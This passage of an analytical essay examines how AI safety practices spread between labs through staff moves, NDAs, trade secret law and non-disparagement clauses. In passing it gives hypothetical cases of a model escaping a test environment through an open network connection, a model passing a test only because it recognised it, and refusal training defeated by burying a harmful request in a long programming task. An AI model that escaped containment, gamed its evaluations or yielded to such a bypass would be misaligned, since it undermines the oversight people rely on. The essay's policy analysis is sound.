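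This suggests that an AI lab that hires an experienced tester may get good tests long before anyone else there can run them. If she leaves, the lab could lose most of what it gained. This dependence also gives her bargaining power, as Singh and Agrawal observe. They don't assume the slow spread is a mistake, because inventors who teach have less time to invent. Safety work may be different, because a lab may need a second person who can check a tester's results before a launch, even if training that person slows the next project.

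The comparison has limits. Singh and Agrawal included only inventions by one person, whereas AI safety tests are usually made by teams and are often software that colleagues can run without understanding every choice behind it. Colleagues might therefore take up a safety test more readily than a patented invention. A company's move into a new field may also lead it both to hire an inventor and to start using her ideas, so Singh and Agrawal say that hiring "facilitates" the use of her ideas, not that it causes it.

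Some employers learn more from new hires than others do. *Learning-by-Hiring* (Song, Almeida and Wu, 2003) studied engineers who moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to transfer when the hiring firm was less tied to its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from what the firm already knew, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's core business. By that logic, a young lab with a small safety team should learn more from a recruit than a lab with its own established tests. Size may also matter. *Markets for Inventors* (Palomeras and Melero, 2010) summarises an earlier study which found that larger start-ups were less effective at absorbing knowledge from hires.

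*Mobility of Engineers and International Knowledge Transfer* (2003), by the same three researchers, examines how a few engineers may have helped Korea and Taiwan catch up in semiconductors. Korean and Taiwanese inventors received no US semiconductor patents in 1983. In 1997 Korea received 386 and Taiwan 267, against 155 for Germany. Song and colleagues identified 28 engineers who had patented in the United States and then in Korea or Taiwan. In their 82 later patents, these engineers drew on the work of their former American employers. Interviews in both countries suggested that such engineers played a significant part in the catch-up, although 28 careers are too few to show how large a part. The firms were also investing heavily and already had some experience with chips, which Song and colleagues consider necessary for making use of what a newcomer knows. Similarly, an AI lab with no safety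 staff may not know how to use its first safety expert's knowledge.

### What flows back to the lab she left

A departure can also benefit the old employer. Corredoira and Rosenkopf studied 154 chip companies and 450 moves by inventors between them from 1980 to 1994. After losing an inventor to a company in a different region, the old employer cited that company's patents about 25% more often. There was no significant increase when the two companies were in the same metropolitan area or the same foreign country.

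An inventor who moves can't bring knowledge back to a firm where she no longer works, so the increase must have another source. Former colleagues may keep talking to her, or may start paying attention to what her new employer publishes. Neighbouring companies probably hear about each other in enough other ways that one more friendship adds little. The finding on distance is less secure than the main result. Corredoira and Rosenkopf also tried three models that compared each pair of companies with itself over time. Two still showed knowledge flowing back, but none clearly confirmed that distance mattered.

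Agrawal, Cockburn and McHale (2006), in *Gone but not Forgotten*, found a similar pattern when inventors moved from one place to another. An inventor's new knowledge flowed to her former location about 50% more than it would have if she had never lived there. They traced much of this to friendships that began at work and outlasted the job, and found no sign that companies' knowledge-management systems were responsible. The effect was nearly twice as large between different technical fields as within one. Specialists in the same field presumably meet at conferences anyway, but a biologist and a machine-learning engineer may know each other only because they once shared an office.

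Distance therefore matters for AI labs. According to Song and colleagues, Almeida and Kogut found in 1999 that chip knowledge stayed local only in regions where engineers often changed employers but seldom moved away. That describes San Francisco's AI labs fairly well. A researcher who moves between two of them adds one more connection to the many they already have, but one who moves from London to San Francisco may connect two labs that had little contact, and each could learn from the other. If her old lab keeps her on garden leave for six months, it delays any benefit to itself as well as to its rival.

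### Published methods, test craft, incidents and release rules

All these studies rely on patents, which are public. Anyone at the hiring firm could have read the recruit's patents before she arrived, yet the firm used them about three times as much afterwards, so publishing an idea doesn't guarantee that another firm will use it. The recruit probably matters even more for safety practices that nobody has published.

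Published methods travel most easily. When a lab describes how it trained a model to refuse dangerous requests and releases the code, a competent rival can repeat the work. Hiring a researcher who has already used the method saves time and helps the rival avoid mistakes, but it is not necessary.

Skill in evaluation, or testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, spreads much more slowly. A paper can give the questions and scores, but it rarely explains why the testers distrusted a particular result or how hard they tried to get the model to succeed before concluding that it couldn't. Two teams can follow the same written procedure and reach different conclusions about the same model. The mover studies are the best guide here, and they suggest that the knowledge may stay with the recruit and a few close colleagues for years.

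Lessons from incidents are hard for other labs to obtain, even though they are easy to explain. If a model escaped from a test environment because someone had left a network connection open, a person who was there could explain the mistake in five minutes, but the lab might not publish the details for fear of bad publicity or a lawsuit. A researcher who moves to another lab can pass on the lesson without naming the old lab or the incident, for example by asking on her first day who checks the network connections. Formal sharing could spread such lessons just as well if labs were willing to report their failures to each other.

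Release rules set out who may approve a launch and under what conditions. The best known are frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities a lab will test for and the safeguards it will require if a model has them. A rival can quickly copy the text, but following it can require senior managers to delay a profitable product, and one new hire is unlikely to make them willing to do that.

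Patents capture none of the last three well. Reinmuth and Rockall offer a little evidence on unpatented know-how. They found that five years after a typical tightening of non-compete law, listed firms' productivity had fallen by about 6%. Productivity depends partly on routines that firms never patent, but it is a very broad measure, and better safety routines might even lower it.

### What Anthropic's founders took from OpenAI

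In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, who had been its vice-president of research, founded Anthropic. Researchers who change labs should be most likely to carry whole routines with them when, as here, colleagues leave together and keep working together. Evidence from two areas of their work differs on how much these people mattered to the spread of safety practices.

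One such practice is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's choices between its answers. Labs use it to make models more helpful and less harmful. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Two of the paper's six authors, Amodei and Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic published papers on assistants trained this way in March and April 2022. Anthropic's founders almost certainly brought practical knowledge with them, such as how to instruct the people who compare the answers. But other labs could adopt the method without them. Meta used it for Llama 2 in 2023, drawing on both labs' papers and a set of human comparisons that Anthropic had released. The method seems to have spread through publication, though the researchers who moved probably helped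 Anthropic use it sooner and better than it otherwise would have.

People mattered more in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Chris Olah led this work at OpenAI, where his team published detailed analyses of image-recognition models in 2020. He then co-founded Anthropic, which published similar work on language models in December 2021 and became the lab best known for interpretability. Other labs could read the same early papers, but Anthropic, where Olah worked, developed their ideas furthest. This resembles Singh and Agrawal's finding that a recruit is the main user of her own earlier ideas.

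OpenAI later used some of that work. In October 2023 Anthropic published a way to split a small language model's internal activity into features that people can interpret, a month after independent researchers published a similar technique. OpenAI reported in June 2024 that it had applied the approach to its GPT-4 model. The published papers are enough to explain this, though old friendships may have helped. Both labs are in San Francisco, and Corredoira and Rosenkopf's results suggest that personal ties would have little extra effect between labs in the same city.

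### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The basic plan in all three is to define dangerous levels of ability, test for them, and tie stronger safeguards to each level.

Former lab employees helped spread the idea, partly through an organisation outside the labs. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, an independent testing group that later became METR, with helping to develop its policy. The group's head, Beth Barnes, had worked at OpenAI. Joining an independent tester rather than a rival lab lets a researcher advise several labs.

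Public pressure explains the timing of companies' safety frameworks better than hiring does. Before its AI summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. At a second summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next one, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs that month, xAI's as a draft. If each company had acted when it hired the right person, the dates would have been scattered. California law has required the largest developers to publish a framework since January 2026.

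The pressure to publish safety frameworks did get companies to write them. But a company can write down a threshold for dangerous biological knowledge in a few weeks without employing anyone who could tell whether a model has crossed it. To apply its rules, it needs people skilled at evaluating models, and it will probably have to hire some of them from labs that already have that skill. A law that makes every developer publish a framework may therefore make it more valuable for evaluators to be able to move freely between labs.

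### Sharing without changing jobs

Labs can also share safety knowledge directly. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities in their models. Direct sharing works well for lessons from incidents because one lab can warn all the others about a new way to trick a model, while a researcher who changes jobs can warn only the new employer, perhaps a year later.

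Cross-lab evaluations reveal more about how each lab tests its models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to cooperate with simulated misuse, while OpenAI's o3 compared well. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, whereas its own models answered more and made more errors. Each lab learned things about its models that its own tests might have missed and saw which problems the other looked for, though much of the judgement behind the tests stayed with the people who ran them.

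Both kinds of sharing depend on what the companies will approve. A lab's lawyers can remove an embarrassing incident from a report to the Forum, but a former employee who knew about it can still remember it. However, a company can authorise its staff to share the details of a test, which a former employee may have no right to do.

Antitrust law complicates sharing safety practices because the labs are competitors. Under the rule of reason, courts generally weigh a joint project's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn a bare agreement to raise prices or limit output without much weighing. An exchange of methods for detecting biological risks is very different from such an agreement, but a promise by the leading labs not to release new models until all of them are ready resembles one much more closely.

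In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* collected experts' views on agreements between rival AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities for safety reasons. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. The Justice Department can tell companies in a "business review letter" whether it would object to a plan, and the FTC can issue advisory opinions. One expert warned of a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Large AI labs could, for example, agree on a safety test too expensive for start-ups to run.

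Another expert doubted that courts could accept safety as a reason for less competition at all, citing the Supreme Court's 1978 decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The court rejected the engineers' argument that they had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. A third preferred that government set binding rules in advance, because they thought developers lack the incentive to protect the public by themselves. The Chamber didn't name its respondents or say how many there were, so the answers are better evidence of the range of arguments than of how common each view is.

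Some senators had already tried the antitrust exemption that most of these experts disliked. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), they secured a narrow exemption for AI companies at an earlier stage of negotiations over the annual defence bill. The dispute is mainly about coordinated slowdowns, so it gives labs less reason to avoid exchanging test methods or incident reports, although a cautious lawyer may not always separate the two so clearly.

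A lab that finds it legally awkward to ask a competitor about its safety tests can still offer a job to the person who designed them, because competing for a rival's staff is ordinary competition. In fact, the Justice Department sued Apple, Google and four other technology companies in 2010 over agreements not to approach each other's employees.

### Whether the risk of losing people discourages safety work

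The hold-up argument predicts that labs will invest less in knowledge that staff can take to a rival. A small model shows when this would apply to safety. Suppose a safety practice costs a lab 10 to develop and is worth 12 to it, through fewer accidents and more trust from customers. With probability *m*, the researcher who develops it leaves for a rival. She takes the practice with her, along with knowledge of how the lab makes its models more capable, and losing that lead costs the lab 8. The practice is then worth

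12 − 8*m*

to the lab on average. At *m* = 0.2 this is 10.4, which is more than the cost, so the lab invests. At *m* = 0.4 it is 8.8, and the lab doesn't. The tipping point is *m* = 0.25.

More movement therefore helps the practice spread only up to a point. The rival has a one in five chance of getting it at *m* = 0.2, but no chance at *m* = 0.4, because nobody develops the practice.

The problem disappears if the researcher carries only safety knowledge, because the lab then loses nothing when she leaves. The practice is worth 12 whatever *m* is, and every move spreads it. If she also takes some capability knowledge, the value of *m* above which the lab stops investing depends on how much she takes. If the lab would lose 4 instead of 8 when she left, it would invest as long as *m* was below 0.5. If it would lose less than 2, it would invest even if she were certain to leave.

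Which case is more realistic depends on her job. People who train models to behave well often know a great deal about making them useful, since reinforcement learning from human feedback does both. Someone who tests for dangerous abilities also has some valuable capability knowledge, because she sees unreleased models and has to be skilled at getting the most out of them. A person who runs incident reviews or drafts release rules needs much less capability knowledge. For most safety staff, the true figure is probably well below that for the people who design a lab's training runs.

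The model may also overstate the loss. It attributes the full 8 to the safety project, but the lab should count only what she learned because of that project. If she already knew the lab's training secrets from an earlier job there, she could take them to a rival whether or not the lab ever funded the safety practice. The lab may have good reason to worry about her leaving, but cancelling the project wouldn't reduce that risk.

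The model also leaves out the incentive to wait for a rival to do the work. Suppose the lab expects a rival to develop the same practice, with a 20% chance that a recruit will then bring it over. Waiting gains the lab an average of 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 without investing anything, while investing gains it only 12 − 10 = 2. Both labs might therefore wait, even though neither has any secrets to lose. This seems unlikely for a test that a lab needs before its next launch, because a recruit may arrive too late. It is more plausible for slow basic research whose benefits every lab would share.

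A non-compete stops both capability knowledge and safety knowledge from moving to other labs. A lab that mainly wants to protect its training secrets could instead limit which staff see them, though testers need access to the models to do their work.

### From people's heads to internal tools

The studies of employees who change jobs date from a time when people did the inventing. AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, now do a growing share of the labs' research, including safety tests. When an agent runs a test, much of the know-how that a person would have remembered is recorded in instructions, code and logs. A log of four hundred failed attempts is far more complete than a researcher's memory of them, and it belongs to the lab. A researcher who changes labs may lawfully take her general skill with her, but if she copies the logs she is probably taking trade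 secrets.

If agents do more of the hands-on safety work, each move could become less useful to the new employer. A researcher who spent two years supervising agents may know which tests her lab ran and what they found, but not how the agents made them work. This would also shift bargaining power from the recruit to the firm, the reverse of what Singh and Agrawal described. Labs would then depend more on formal sharing, which would at least become easier because more of the know-how would be in tools that a company can send to a competitor in a day, rather than in its employees' judgement.

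Agents could also make a small amount of knowledge more useful. Suppose the recruit remembers only that a certain kind of test exposed a serious flaw. In the past, her new team might have needed months to rebuild the test. With capable agents, the team might have a working version within a week, and her hint would be almost as useful as the original code. Agents might also help colleagues use her ideas without her, which was the slow step in the patent studies.

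A researcher's judgement about which results to trust is likely to become a larger part of what she brings to a new lab. Written instructions don't fully capture the experience needed to tell when a model passed a test only because it recognised the test. If fewer people get that experience because AI agents do the routine work, a restriction that keeps an experienced researcher away from a lab will do more harm.

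## What confidentiality terms stop a departing researcher from sharing

A researcher who joins a rival lab still owes her old employer confidentiality, whether she moved over a weekend or after a year of leave. She may design safety tests for the new lab, but she may not tell her new colleagues everything she learned at the old one. That limit comes from her NDA and from trade secret law, which applies even to people who never signed an agreement.

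### How an NDA differs from trade secret law

An NDA can cover much more than American trade secret law does. *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, by the law professors Hrdy and Seaman, explains that employers often sue a former employee on both grounds. She can then lose the contract claim even if the court finds no trade secret.

| | Trade secret law | A typical broad NDA |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Valuable secrets that the owner takes reasonable steps to protect | Any information that fits the contract's definition |
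| General skill and public knowledge | Free to use | Often covered, at least on paper |
| Duration | Until the information is no longer secret or valuable | Usually no end date |
| What the employer must prove | That the information was a secret, and that someone wrongly acquired, disclosed or used it | That the contract covers the information, and that the worker disclosed or used it |
| Who may be liable | The worker, and a new employer that wrongly acquires or uses the secret | The worker who signed |

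Which side bears the burden of proof can decide a trade secret case. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies against a competitor, XP Power, and ordered a new trial. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* explains that the trial court had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove Comet's claimed secrets could be discovered lawfully or worked out from its products.

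Most non-disclosure agreements forbid the worker to use the information as well as to disclose it. A researcher whose old team spent four months on an automatic grader that turned out to be unreliable might steer her new colleagues away from the idea without saying why. She would have disclosed almost nothing, but she would arguably have used what she knows. Trade secret law may also cover this. According to the official commentary on the model statute that most states have adopted, expensive research showing that a process doesn't work can be a trade secret.

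### Contracts that work like non-competes

About 57% of American employees definitely or probably had an NDA in 2017, and another 8.5% didn't know whether they had one. Hrdy and Seaman take these estimates from a survey of over 33,000 people by Balasubramanian, Starr and Yamaguchi, who also estimated that 88% of firms use NDAs. The FTC estimates that non-competes bind about one worker in five. *Employment Restrictions on Resource Transferability and Value Appropriation from Employees* (2024), the published version of the survey paper, reports that employers tend to bundle such restrictions. A ban on non-competes therefore leaves many of the workers it frees still bound by an NDA.

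Hrdy and Seaman collected 446 confidentiality agreements that employers had disclosed in federal trade secret cases between May 2016 and May 2017. The vast majority covered "confidential" or "proprietary" information as well as trade secrets. About 40% did not expressly exclude information that was public or generally known in the industry, they report in ProMarket's *Confidentiality Agreements Can Act Like Noncompetes* (2024). Almost all the contracts banned use as well as disclosure, and hardly any had a time limit. Nearly half provided for the payment of legal fees. The sample may not be typical, because employers that sue over secrets may have unusually strict terms.

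They argue that such a contract can work like a non-compete because its definition of confidential information is broad enough to include a worker's ordinary skill. The contract forbids her to use that skill, but she can't do a similar job without it, so she breaches the contract by working in her field, and a court may order her to stop. The restriction can also outlast a non-compete, which would expire after a year or so.

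In *Brown v. TGS Management* (2020), a California appeal court refused to enforce the confidentiality terms in a securities trader's contract because they amounted to a non-compete. The contract defined confidential information to include anything "used or usable in" trading securities, which the trader argued would keep him out of the business for the rest of his life. In 2022, a San Francisco trial court found Google's NDA unenforceable because it did not ensure that employees could use skills they had learned at Google or share them with prospective employers. Hrdy, writing on the law blog Written Description (2023), called that opinion "quite extreme". Other courts don't have to follow it, and it doesn't govern Google DeepMind's London contracts. English law makes a similar distinction, though. In *Faccenda Chicken v Fowler* (1986), the Court of Appeal held that former employees may use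 the skill and knowledge they gained in a job, but not trade secrets or information that is confidential to the same degree.

Most American courts still presume that an NDA is enforceable. Hrdy and Seaman want courts to presume it unenforceable if it covers more than trade secrets, and to make the employer prove that its terms protect real secrets and don't work like a non-compete. The duty of confidentiality would also end when the information became public. These changes would help a safety researcher who wants to use her skill in designing tests. They would do much less for one who wants to describe an unpublished accident at her old lab, because the accident is a real secret even if it has no commercial value.

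### When a court assumes that secrets will leak

In some states, an employer can keep a former employee from taking a new job without showing that she took or revealed anything. Under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, the employer argues that the new job is so similar to the old one that she can't help using the employer's secrets. The leading case is *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995). William Redmond, a manager at PepsiCo, knew its plans for sports drinks and had accepted a job at Quaker Oats, which made Gatorade. A federal appeals court upheld an order that kept him out of the job for several months. He had never signed a non-compete, but the court also found that he would inevitably breach his ordinary confidentiality agreement, which helped justify the order.

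California rejects the inevitable disclosure doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a state appeal court reasoned that the doctrine would turn a confidentiality agreement into a non-compete after the fact. A researcher there is not liable merely for knowing a secret and taking a similar job.

Research on stronger trade secret protection gives mixed results. *Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Hsu and Barankay, 2018) compared inventors under state court rulings for and against inevitable disclosure. Rulings that favoured employers reduced innovation as measured by patents, though some of the fall may only mean that firms kept inventions secret instead of patenting them. The study found no evidence that inventors moving less caused the fall. The results fitted better with a loss of motivation, since inventors have less reason to impress other employers if they can't easily join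 them.

In *Law and Innovation*, Png (2017) studied states that adopted the model trade secrets statute in different years and found that stronger protection was associated with more research spending at large companies and in high-technology industries. Together, the two studies' results resemble what Johnson and colleagues found for non-competes, where spending rose and patents fell. Both studies measure commercial invention, so they provide little evidence about safety practices. The loss of motivation could still matter for safety staff, whose best work is often an internal test that no outsider sees.

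### From Waymo to xAI

The best-known dispute over a departing engineer before the current AI boom concerned self-driving cars. Anthony Levandowski downloaded about 14,000 files from Google's self-driving project in December 2015, left the next month and founded a company that Uber soon bought. Google's project became Waymo, which sued Uber in 2017. The judge ordered Uber to keep Levandowski away from its work on lidar, the laser sensors that help these cars detect their surroundings. Uber settled early in the trial, in February 2018, agreeing to give Waymo shares worth about $245 million and not to use Waymo's confidential information. Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received an 18-month prison sentence, but President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

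Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, brought a similar claim in August 2025 against Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that he had copied the source code of its Grok chatbot. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to hand over his devices and return xAI's confidential information. Until xAI confirmed that he no longer had any of its information, the order also barred him from any role in generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor, and from discussing generative AI with anyone who worked for a competitor.

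The confidentiality agreement had the effect of a non-compete, in a state that bans non-competes. The order was temporary and based on evidence of copying, but its ban on discussion had no exception for safety. Taken literally, it would have stopped Li from telling a friend at a rival lab about a published way to make chatbots more cautious. OpenAI withdrew its offer, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the dispute by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. Meanwhile, the FBI had searched Li's home and car and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation.

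In September 2025, xAI sued OpenAI itself over Li and other departing employees. Judge Rita Lin, who was handling both cases, gave her provisional view in *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). One engineer had allegedly copied source code to his own device the day after accepting OpenAI's offer. Lin wrote that this was not enough to suggest he used the code at OpenAI. If it were, a company could face a claim whenever a new hire had taken files without its knowledge.

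The judge dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI in February 2026, and in June she dismissed an amended version without letting xAI try again. In the amended complaint, xAI treated questions about Li's past projects as an attempt to obtain secrets. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes the judge's reply that treating questions this way could "expose employers to liability any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". A California lab can therefore ask a safety researcher what she worked on and how she approaches a problem, but it can't ask her to bring test code from her former employer.

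Even a lab with a good claim may struggle to prove that a rival used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden contrast AI with an earlier case about self-driving cars, in which a company sued a start-up that had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an executive left the company. An expert testified that nobody could have developed the technology independently so fast. But nobody can easily tell from a chatbot's answers whether a stolen file helped to train it. Safety tests may be easier to trace, because labs often describe them when they release a model, and a former employer could recognise its own questions or scoring rules. A copied internal rule about who checks the network connections would leave no such evidence.

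Companies still sue over trade secrets. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that lawyers see these suits as a powerful tool against competitors and former staff, because competition for engineers is fierce and other legal protections for AI technology are weak. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that former Apple employees had emailed themselves internal information before they left. In October, OpenAI agreed not to use the alleged secrets while the case continues (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI agrees not to use alleged Apple trade secrets amid ongoing lawsuit*). The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an order against their use (Claims Journal, 2026, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*).

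OpenAI countersued in November, alleging that one of its former employees copied dozens of documents and presented OpenAI's plans for unreleased devices to senior Apple staff. Hines (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires back at Apple with trade secrets countersuit* that Apple called this an attempt to distract from Apple's own case. The dispute has little to do with AI safety, but like the Waymo and xAI cases it centres on files that people allegedly took with them. A safety researcher in California who leaves every file behind is unlikely to face a case like these. She may still say less than the law allows, because she can't be sure she won't be sued and a lawsuit would cost her far more than it would cost the lab.

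### What she may repeat about a failed test

Suppose a lab trains a model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons. The model refuses reliably in ordinary conversation, but when a researcher hides the same request in a long programming task, the model helps. She traces the failure to the training data. To save money, the lab had used only short conversations to teach refusal, and had spent most of its budget on a new method that made the model much better at programming.

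A departing researcher joins a rival in California. She took no files, and her old contract covers "all non-public information relating to the company's models, research or methods".

| What she knows | Trade secret law | Her NDA, read literally |
|---|---|---|
| The refusal score the lab published | Free to repeat | Free to repeat, because this NDA covers only non-public information |
| How to design and run a careful test | Free to use as general skill | Possibly covered, if she learned it from the lab's unpublished methods |
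| That short conversations may not teach a model to refuse during long tasks | Uncertain if only the lab's research had shown it | Covered |
| The exact test questions and the model's answers | Probably protected | Covered |
| The new programming method and the mix of training data | Almost certainly protected if the lab kept them secret | Covered |

The lesson in the third row would help her new employer most, but she can't fully explain it without revealing something about how her old lab trained its model. She could leave out the programming method and say only that refusal training should include long tasks. But even that advice came from an unpublished experiment, and a competitor could save money by learning it.

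The safest course for a departing researcher is to propose testing her new lab's model on long tasks, which any competent tester might suggest, and let her colleagues find out whether it has the weakness she saw at her old lab. Trade secret law allows independent discovery, but a discovery may not count as independent if she chose the test because she already knew what it would reveal. And if the model passes the test, her colleagues won't learn why she was worried.

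General confidentiality terms treat safety and capability information the same way because they depend on where information came from and whether it is public. A warning about chemical weapons and a trick for faster training are both non-public information about a model. A researcher also can't assume that trade secret law excludes safety methods. According to Beck Reed Riden, xAI's amended complaint against OpenAI listed "proprietary safety tuning protocols" among its alleged secrets. The case ended before a court decided whether those methods qualified as trade secrets.

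A contract could instead let former staff describe types of failure and ways to test for them, while still protecting code, training data and test questions. Separate rules on reports to the authorities can override an NDA, but they don't cover a researcher who advises her new team.

### Who decides what a lab publishes

The simplest way for a lab to free a former researcher to discuss a finding is to publish it. Once published, the finding is no longer a trade secret, and a well-drafted NDA no longer covers it. The people who approve the lab's papers therefore also decide how much former employees may say.

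In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its process for approving research papers stricter. According to current and former staff, the lab delayed generative AI papers it considered strategic by six months, and researchers needed approval from several colleagues to publish. One employee said the lab had blocked a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, for fear of seeming hostile.

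Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its teams could still publish under the new rules. A person close to the company told the newspaper that it did not block papers on security flaws, but published them after giving the affected companies time to fix the flaws. That account and the complaint about the Gemini paper can both be true, because a comparison showing that Gemini is less safe than another model need not describe a security flaw. The complaint comes from one unnamed employee, so it is weak evidence of a general practice.

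A six-month delay in publication may make little difference to a researcher who spends the same six months on garden leave. Suppose she finishes a paper in January and resigns in February. The lab publishes it in July, and she can discuss it freely when she starts her new job in August. If the lab refuses to publish the paper, she may have to keep its contents confidential indefinitely. Permanently blocking a few important safety papers could therefore restrict her more than delaying every paper by a fixed period.

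Governments can also force labs to publish some information. California requires AI developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that in March 2026 xAI failed to have the law suspended during its court challenge. Such a summary would probably not reveal that a lab taught refusal with short conversations only, but an NDA cannot keep the training facts it does disclose secret.

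### The case for secrecy

Labs have good reasons to keep some safety work confidential. A detailed account of how a model helped with a chemical weapon may help someone make one. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards is dangerous until the lab has fixed the weakness, and perhaps longer if other labs' models share it. Even harmless test questions lose their value once public, because developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then pass without being any safer.

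Theft is also a real risk. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while secretly involved with Chinese technology companies. If thieves obtained a leading model's weights, the numbers from training that make it work, they could run the model without the lab's monitoring and remove its safeguards.

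Broad NDAs add little protection against someone like Ding, who had already broken criminal law. *Loosening the Confidentiality Straitjacket* (2026) in effect replies to employers who fear narrower contracts that trade secret law already covers the most valuable information. But labs can't do without NDAs, because a company that seeks trade secret protection has to show that it took reasonable steps to keep its information secret. xAI attached its employees' confidentiality agreements to its complaint to show this.

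Employers in California also have fewer alternatives to confidentiality agreements because they can't use non-competes. IPWatchdog's *The New Challenge to Employee Confidentiality Agreements* (2023) explains that companies like non-competes because they avoid disputes over whether someone breached confidentiality. A California lab has to rely on its NDAs and on limiting what each employee can see.

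These reasons justify secrecy about particular details much better than secrecy about everything a researcher learned. A lab can protect its weights and an unfixed flaw while allowing a former employee to say that refusal training should include long tasks. Someone has to judge the cases in between, and only the lab knows how much a given lesson would reveal. The lab could let former staff submit a short description of what they want to share, and promise to answer within, say, 30 days. It might refuse too often, but a researcher who now says nothing because she is unsure what she may share would at least have someone to ask.

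## How non-disparagement clauses and equity at risk discourage criticism

A non-disparagement clause can stop a researcher from criticizing her former lab even if she reveals nothing confidential, because it also forbids criticism based on what the lab has published. Employers seldom sue over these clauses, and they may not need to, because a small chance of a ruinous loss can be enough to keep people quiet. Until 2024, OpenAI made the possible loss unusually large.

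### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign exit agreements since at least 2017, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Employees who signed gave up legal claims against the company and promised never to disparage it. If they broke that promise, they were liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit.

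From 2019, OpenAI tied the agreement to vested equity, which employees held as share-like units. A separation letter, which Hasnain quotes from Vox's reporting, gave people with vested units 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain such Units". In two cases that Vox examined, the paperwork expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. A company normally pays for a promise of silence, for instance with severance, but OpenAI was offering these people only what they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider, called a threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual".

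OpenAI could also pressure former employees without cancelling their equity, by excluding them from the sales it arranged. Beth Barnes, the head of METR, recalled in a comment on the LessWrong post that chances to sell came only occasionally and that the company had not let her donate her units or give them to a colleague.

Signers also had to keep the agreement secret, "now and forever", so outsiders could easily misread their silence. Suppose ten people leave a safety team, and outsiders think there is a 50% chance that the lab has a serious problem. If it does, and each person is free to talk and has a 20% chance of speaking up, the chance that all ten stay silent is only 0.8^10 ≈ 11%. Outsiders who hear nothing should therefore lower their estimate from 50% to about 10%. If a clause cuts each person's chance of speaking up to 2%, the chance that all ten stay silent about a real problem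 rises to 82%, and the estimate should fall only to 45%. Outsiders who don't know about the clause will still lower it to 10%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement when he left in April 2024. He expected to lose nearly $2 million in equity, by his estimate at least 85% of his family's net worth. Because he hadn't signed, he could say publicly what he had turned down. In mid-May, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported the terms of the agreement, and the company backed down within a week.

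On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former staff from existing ones, except where the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. A mutual clause gives the employee something in return, but it restricts her public criticism as much as a one-sided clause would. Senior employees are probably the most able to negotiate such terms, and they are also more likely to know something important.

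The releases caused confusion. OpenAI told one former employee by email that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", while it released another only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. He realised that he still had to keep the agreement secret, so he couldn't announce his release until he had written to the company for permission. Barnes doubted the legal status of her email because the original agreement allowed changes only in writing signed by both sides.

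According to the LessWrong post, more than 500 people might have signed, and five of them had publicly reported being released. Some of the 500 held senior posts at government AI safety institutes or at groups that evaluate AI models. The post proposed that anyone free to speak should say so, which would make the others' silence more noticeable. One commenter objected that officials and evaluators avoid disparaging companies anyway because they don't want to seem partisan. That is a fair point in ordinary circumstances, but it matters less if an official finds something the public should know.

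### What OpenAI's leaders knew

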